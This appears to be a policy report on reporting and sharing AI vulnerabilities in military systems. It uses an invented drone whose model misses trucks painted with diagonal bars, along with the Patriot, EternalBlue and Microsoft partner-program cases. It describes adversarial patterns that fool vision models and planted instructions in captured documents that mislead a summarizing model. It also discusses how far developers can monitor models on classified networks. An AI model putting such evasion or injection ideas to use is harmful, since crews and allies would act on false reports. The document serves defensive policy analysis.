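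The third level could ground the drone until every crew has a working heat sensor and orders to use it. That gives the rule some force, but also gives the official a reason to avoid it. If drones are scarce, commanders will press to have the bars treated as a program-level matter, and the airfield cameras may then be overlooked. In the invented case, the response should be department-wide because the base model is shared.

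The draft does not expressly require the department to tell vendors about weaknesses. The program would spread lessons learned "as appropriate" and provide a way to share logs, system data and information about models when needed for an analysis. Vendors could be among the recipients, though the draft does not name them. The official would also have to protect classified and proprietary information, and the need-to-know rule would still apply. The benefit is that one office would finally be able to match the drone report with the airfield report, if both places filed one.

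Congress would receive an unclassified report each year from 2027 to 2031, which could include a classified annex. It would give the number of weakness reports at each level and the main trends. The public might learn that the department had handled, say, 60 program-level weaknesses, but not which weapons had them.

The House Armed Services Committee approved the bill on 4 June 2026 by 44 votes to 12, and MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* lists the reporting program among its contents. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still listed AI incident and vulnerability reporting among the subjects of the bills before Congress. The House later passed its bill by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. In early December, Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip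 US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* described the act as in the final stretch of negotiations. The reporting program was therefore not yet law, and negotiators often drop or rewrite provisions at that stage. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins in early January, the process has to start again.

A separate bill, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would create a civilian counterpart. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a voluntary program and a national database of AI flaws. The university group could report the bars there. If both bills became law, the same flaw might be listed under different names in the civilian and military databases unless someone with access to both compared them. The defense official could compare them without revealing anything, because reading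 a public database does not disclose what the reader is looking for.

### What developers can see on classified networks

Developers of large language models normally find many weaknesses by monitoring their own services. When thousands of people use a model on the company's computers, the company can search the traffic for planted instructions, adjust a filter and check the next day whether the attacks have stopped. On a classified network, much of this depends on what the government allows.

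The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms in February 2026. In a court filing in the lawsuit that followed, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, stated that the company could not see what military users typed into its model, switch the model off or alter it remotely. Updates needed approval from the government and the cloud company that hosts the model. Anthropic had a reason to stress these limits, because it was answering the charge that it could sabotage military operations. But if the account is right, a planted instruction could mislead the model for months without its developer noticing.

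OpenAI described a different arrangement when it announced its own agreement with the department the same month. Its models would run in the cloud, the company would keep control of its safety filters, and cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers would stay involved. OpenAI was defending the deal against critics at the time, and the announcement did not establish how much of the classified traffic those employees could read.

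Cleared staff can solve part of this problem. If a sentence hidden in a captured document misleads the model that summarizes it, a cleared engineer with access to the document can find the sentence and adjust the filter on the spot. But the engineer cannot show the document to the uncleared colleagues who train the next version of the model. One solution is to write a document that uses the same trick but describes an invented unit in an invented war, and have an official approve it for release. The colleagues can then train the model to resist the trick without seeing anything secret.

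The number of cleared employees also limits how many answers a company can check. If a system produces 200,000 answers a day and ten cleared engineers can each check 50, they see one answer in 400. Automatic monitoring could flag suspicious answers for them, but only if the government lets the company install it and keep the logs long enough to examine.

The developer of the drone's base model sold a copy of the weights, has no engineers on the military's networks, and receives no video from the drones. The drone's vendor may have cleared staff who see the failures, but they cannot repair the version of the model that everyone else buys. In its next purchase, the army could require the vendor to use a base model whose developer has at least one cleared contact, and could approve in advance what that person may tell the engineers who train the model.

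## Sharing with allies and the risk of leaks

The allied army in the invented case flies the same drone as the American army, and its drones miss the same barred trucks. It probably has engineers and crews with clearances from their own government, but they can't read the test report until an American official with authority over foreign disclosure agrees to release it.

### How a classified finding can lawfully reach an ally

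A REL TO marking that lists the ally's country means that somebody has already approved sharing the report with that ally, while a NOFORN marking means that sharing it needs a new approval. A Department of Defense manual (2012) told staff to apply such restrictions "only where clearly warranted". NOFORN can also appear on controlled unclassified information, as it does in training examples from DCSA, the agency that examines companies for facility clearances. Removing the Secret parts of the report may therefore not be enough to let the ally read the rest.

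The rules behind the marking come from the National Disclosure Policy, which the government gives only to the officials who apply it. Outsiders can learn how it works from the directive that carries it out, the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992). The text is more than 30 years old, so the details may have changed. The official who approves a release must represent the part of the department that produced the information, and the release must meet five criteria:

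- It fits American foreign policy toward the country.
- It fits American military and security objectives, including the protection of advanced technology.
- The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
- The United States gains at least as much as the information is worth.
- The release contains only what its purpose requires.

The drone report could easily meet the fourth criterion if American units rely on what allied drones see. The fifth favors telling the ally when the drone fails and what to do about it, without disclosing the exact pattern.

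The ally must also accept conditions, usually through a standing agreement between the two governments on protecting each other's secrets. The ally promises to give the information only to cleared people who need to know it, and to report any leak promptly. The information travels through government channels, so a test engineer can't call a counterpart in the allied army to pass it on.

The ally also may not reveal the information to a third country, or even admit to having it, without written permission from the American agency that produced it. The United States accepts the same limit on classified information it receives from other governments. If the ally had found the bars first and told the Americans in confidence, the Americans would need its consent before warning another country that flies the drone. Governments share more readily when they know who holds their secrets, but each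 request for consent takes time.

Similarly, a country that bought American arms needs permission to pass them on. The White House's *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) called that process "onerous" and ordered a plan to reduce it. The order does not cover test reports, but if drones pass more easily from one army to another, any flaw in them will too, and more foreign crews will need a warning.

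### When the finding is for American eyes only

Under the 1992 directive, officials withhold specific information about a weapon's vulnerabilities until a sale is concluded. After that, they "may" disclose classified information up to the level the buyer needs for operation, maintenance and training, but they have no duty to do so. The ally therefore chose the drone without knowing its faults, and it may not hear about faults that testers find later.

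The ally can't easily ask for the test report, either. To avoid raising false hopes and attracting requests that officials would have to refuse, the directive tells them to remove, when practical, references to unreleasable documents from the material they share. An allied officer who reads everything the Americans have supplied about the drone may therefore find no sign that the report exists. Officials must record their reasons when they refuse a release, but this requirement doesn't apply if nobody proposes releasing the report.

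Keeping the finding from the ally can also hurt Americans. Suppose an allied drone watches a road while American infantry moves through the next valley. American crews have orders to check the heat sensor before they report an empty road, but the allied crew has no such orders. It reports that the road is empty, and a column of barred trucks drives into the infantry's flank.

The Americans could protect the ally without explaining the flaw. The vendor could send it the retrained model as a routine update, though an army that doesn't know the update is urgent may not install it until the next maintenance period. A coalition commander could order every crew to use the heat sensor. The directive also lets certain senior American commanders disclose information, up to Top Secret, to an allied force taking part in the fighting if combined operations require it. Disclosure helps only if the commander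 has heard of the report, and the allied crews would be learning in combat what they could have practiced in peacetime.

It would be better to settle the matter before the sale. Under the directive, planning for foreign involvement should begin at the start of a weapon program. The directive also provides for a letter that lists what subordinate offices may release, to whom and when. The drone office could use that letter to promise to tell every buyer the conditions of failure and the mitigations within, say, ten days of a confirmed test. As in the tear-line example, the exact pattern would stay with the engineers who need it.

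### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Israel warned the US Army about a weakness in the Patriot, an air defense system both were using against Iraqi Scud missiles, but 28 American soldiers still died. The fault was in conventional software rather than AI. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes what happened.

After the Patriot's radar detected a missile, its computer predicted where the missile would be next and looked only there. This window is called the range gate. The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer kept only 24 bits. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick. After 100 hours, the error was

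*100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds*.

A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second, so the window was in the wrong place:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts assume a missile moving at about 2,000 meters per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 meters per second. At that speed the last figure would be about 575 meters, and the radar would still have been searching the wrong area.

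The Israelis discovered the shift because they had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against recorders, fearing that the devices might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a shift of 20 percent after eight hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grew in proportion to time, so it would reach that limit after 20 hours (8 × 50/20). Army officials did not make this calculation. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a stretch.

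They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the window and that a software change was on its way, but they did not specify how long was too long. On 25 February a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud approached. The battery did not engage it, and the Scud hit a barracks. The corrected software arrived the next day, after delays in arranging air and road transport.

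The crew could have prevented the error by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every four hours would have taken at most nine minutes a day. The crew needed only an instruction to restart, which the Army had the data to write two weeks before the attack.

Israel shared what it knew, but the Americans acted on it too slowly and passed it on too vaguely. Nothing in GAO's account suggests that secrecy delayed the warning. An ally told only that the drone "may miss some marked vehicles" would be in much the same position as the crew at Dhahran. It would also need to know the conditions under which the drone fails. Such a warning matters even more for AI because a fix can take longer. The Army corrected the clock software within five days of receiving the data, but the drone's crews may wait two years for a new model.

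The case also shows that an army can miss useful data by keeping its allies uninformed. The best data came from Israel, and an ally that knew about the bars could look for them in its own flight recordings and report what it found.

### What allies share about AI

Most of what allied governments have published about AI security is general guidance. In April 2024, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued joint advice on deploying AI systems securely. In May 2025, agencies from most of these countries added advice on protecting the data that AI systems use.

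The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a guideline from a working group on military AI, explains altered inputs, poisoned training data and attacks that extract information about a model from its answers. It recommends testing models with blurred and brightened pictures and with data that reflect different lighting and sensor positions, and cautions that no single defense deals with every weakness. An allied engineer who followed this advice might find that the drone does badly at dusk, but would find the diagonal bars only by luck.

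National and alliance rules are similarly general. NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021, with principles for responsible use, and revised it in 2024. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI in November 2024, which governs how its own staff develop and use such systems. Neither can require an American program office to release a test report. Allies increasingly need such reports because they now buy the same AI products. In 2025 NATO acquired a version of Maven Smart System, targeting software that American forces also use. A weakness in the American version could therefore matter to NATO's staff, unless the two versions use different models.

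Allies are more likely to share findings about particular systems when they test together. Under AUKUS, a defense partnership, Australia, Britain and the United States flew and drove AI-equipped vehicles together at a trial in England in April 2023. They exchanged models and retrained some of them during flight. A partner that receives a model can look for its weaknesses itself. Later that year the three countries tested robotic vehicles in Australia against electronic attack, lasers and interference with navigation signals. Their public announcements did not list the faults they found, but any such list would probably be classified, so the partners may have shared the results with one another.

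Joint testing may become more common. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) reports that the American defense act for 2026 sets up a program with Israel and other partners for joint research and testing, including on AI. If the drone's range test had been a joint one, the ally would have seen the barred trucks disappear from the screen when the Americans did. Warning a third country could still be slow, because the 1992 directive forbids disclosing "combined information" without the agreement of all parties, and that term probably covers the results of a joint test.

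### EternalBlue and theft from a small circle

An official who worries that an ally will leak the report has to compare that risk with the risk of a leak at home. EternalBlue was a program the NSA used to break into Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing software. According to press reports citing former officials, the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the program. The public still doesn't know who was in the group or how they got it.

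Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after the NSA learned of the theft and warned the company. Many users had not installed it. On 12 May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locking the files on each and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. Most of the infected computers in Britain's health service ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available.

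The case weakens the assumption that a secret is safe because few people know it. Had NSA told Microsoft several years earlier, far fewer computers would have lacked the patch in 2017, but the agency would have lost a valuable source of intelligence. The US government makes that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The drone office has less to lose by warning an ally, because it gains no intelligence from the drone's weakness.

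The thieves took a working tool, which was much more useful to attackers than a description of the flaw. That is a reason to store the drone's exact pattern apart from the report. The army should also have a warning to its allies written and approved before any theft. NSA could turn to a vendor able to produce a patch quickly, but the drone office could offer only the heat sensor and other mitigations, which won't help crews who hear about them too late.

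Restricting a document to Americans does not prevent leaks by Americans who have access to it. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a security clearance, who had posted classified documents in an online chat group. Some were marked NOFORN, meaning they could not be released to foreign nationals. He later pleaded guilty.

### Microsoft's partner program

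Groups that share vulnerability details also leak them, and the case outsiders know most about is commercial. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products so that they can protect their customers sooner. Its partners have included at least a dozen Chinese companies, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

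Microsoft has publicly confirmed one breach. After investigating a disclosure of confidential program data, it found that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies had broken its nondisclosure agreement and removed the firm from the program (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*). In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange mail servers before a worldwide hacking campaign.

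In the 2025 case, attackers used flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft product for sharing documents, to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quotes a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, who said program partners had received notices about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had found attacks as early as 7 July, one day before the first patch.

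The researcher called a leak from the program the "likeliest scenario". The dates are consistent with a leak but don't prove one. Another researcher had demonstrated a SharePoint attack at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, so people outside the program already knew the product was vulnerable, and the attackers may have found the flaws themselves. Microsoft investigated a possible leak, but when Bloomberg asked about the results, a spokesman declined to discuss them and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

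Microsoft changed the program anyway. It no longer sends code that demonstrates a flaw to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. China, for example, requires a report within two days. These partners now get only a general written description, and only when the patch comes out. Chinese partners used to learn of flaws at least 24 hours before the public. The partners' customers, most of whom have nothing to do with hacking, now get protection later.

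### How large a circle, and whom to admit

The risk of a leak depends on how long people hold a secret as well as on how many hold it. With the earlier invented figure of a one in 2,000 chance per reader per year, the risks are:

| Readers | Time they hold the secret | Chance that it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 weeks | 0.4% |
| 20 | 2 years | 2% |
| 20 | 5 years | 5% |
| 200 | 2 years | 18% |

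In the table, a secret is safer with a large group for two weeks than with a small group for five years. Microsoft's program can admit many companies partly because a patch usually follows soon. The drone takes two years to repair, so the exact pattern should be shared with far fewer people than a software flaw. The table leaves out theft from a shared archive, which is probably closer to what happened with EternalBlue.

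Vetting has to cover the government a recipient answers to as well as the recipient itself. Hangzhou DPTech broke an agreement it had signed, and closer vetting of the company might have revealed that risk. But even an honest company can face a law that conflicts with its agreement. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) quotes a researcher who thought it reasonable for Microsoft to choose two old Chinese security companies with large global businesses, provided they were not on a sanctions list. Those criteria cover a company's record but not what its government can demand. American disclosure policy goes further. Officials assess a foreign government's intent and ability to protect secrets, and American security experts may visit to review its practices.

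In the drone case, the ally's government is the customer and has its own crews to protect, so it has a strong reason to keep the vulnerability secret. Its contractors and any third country's army that borrows its drones may have weaker reasons.

The Americans could make a leak easier to trace by giving each recipient a different pattern, if the test team found several that work. An enemy truck painted with the ally's version would suggest that the ally's copy had leaked, though the enemy might have found the same pattern independently or altered it before painting.
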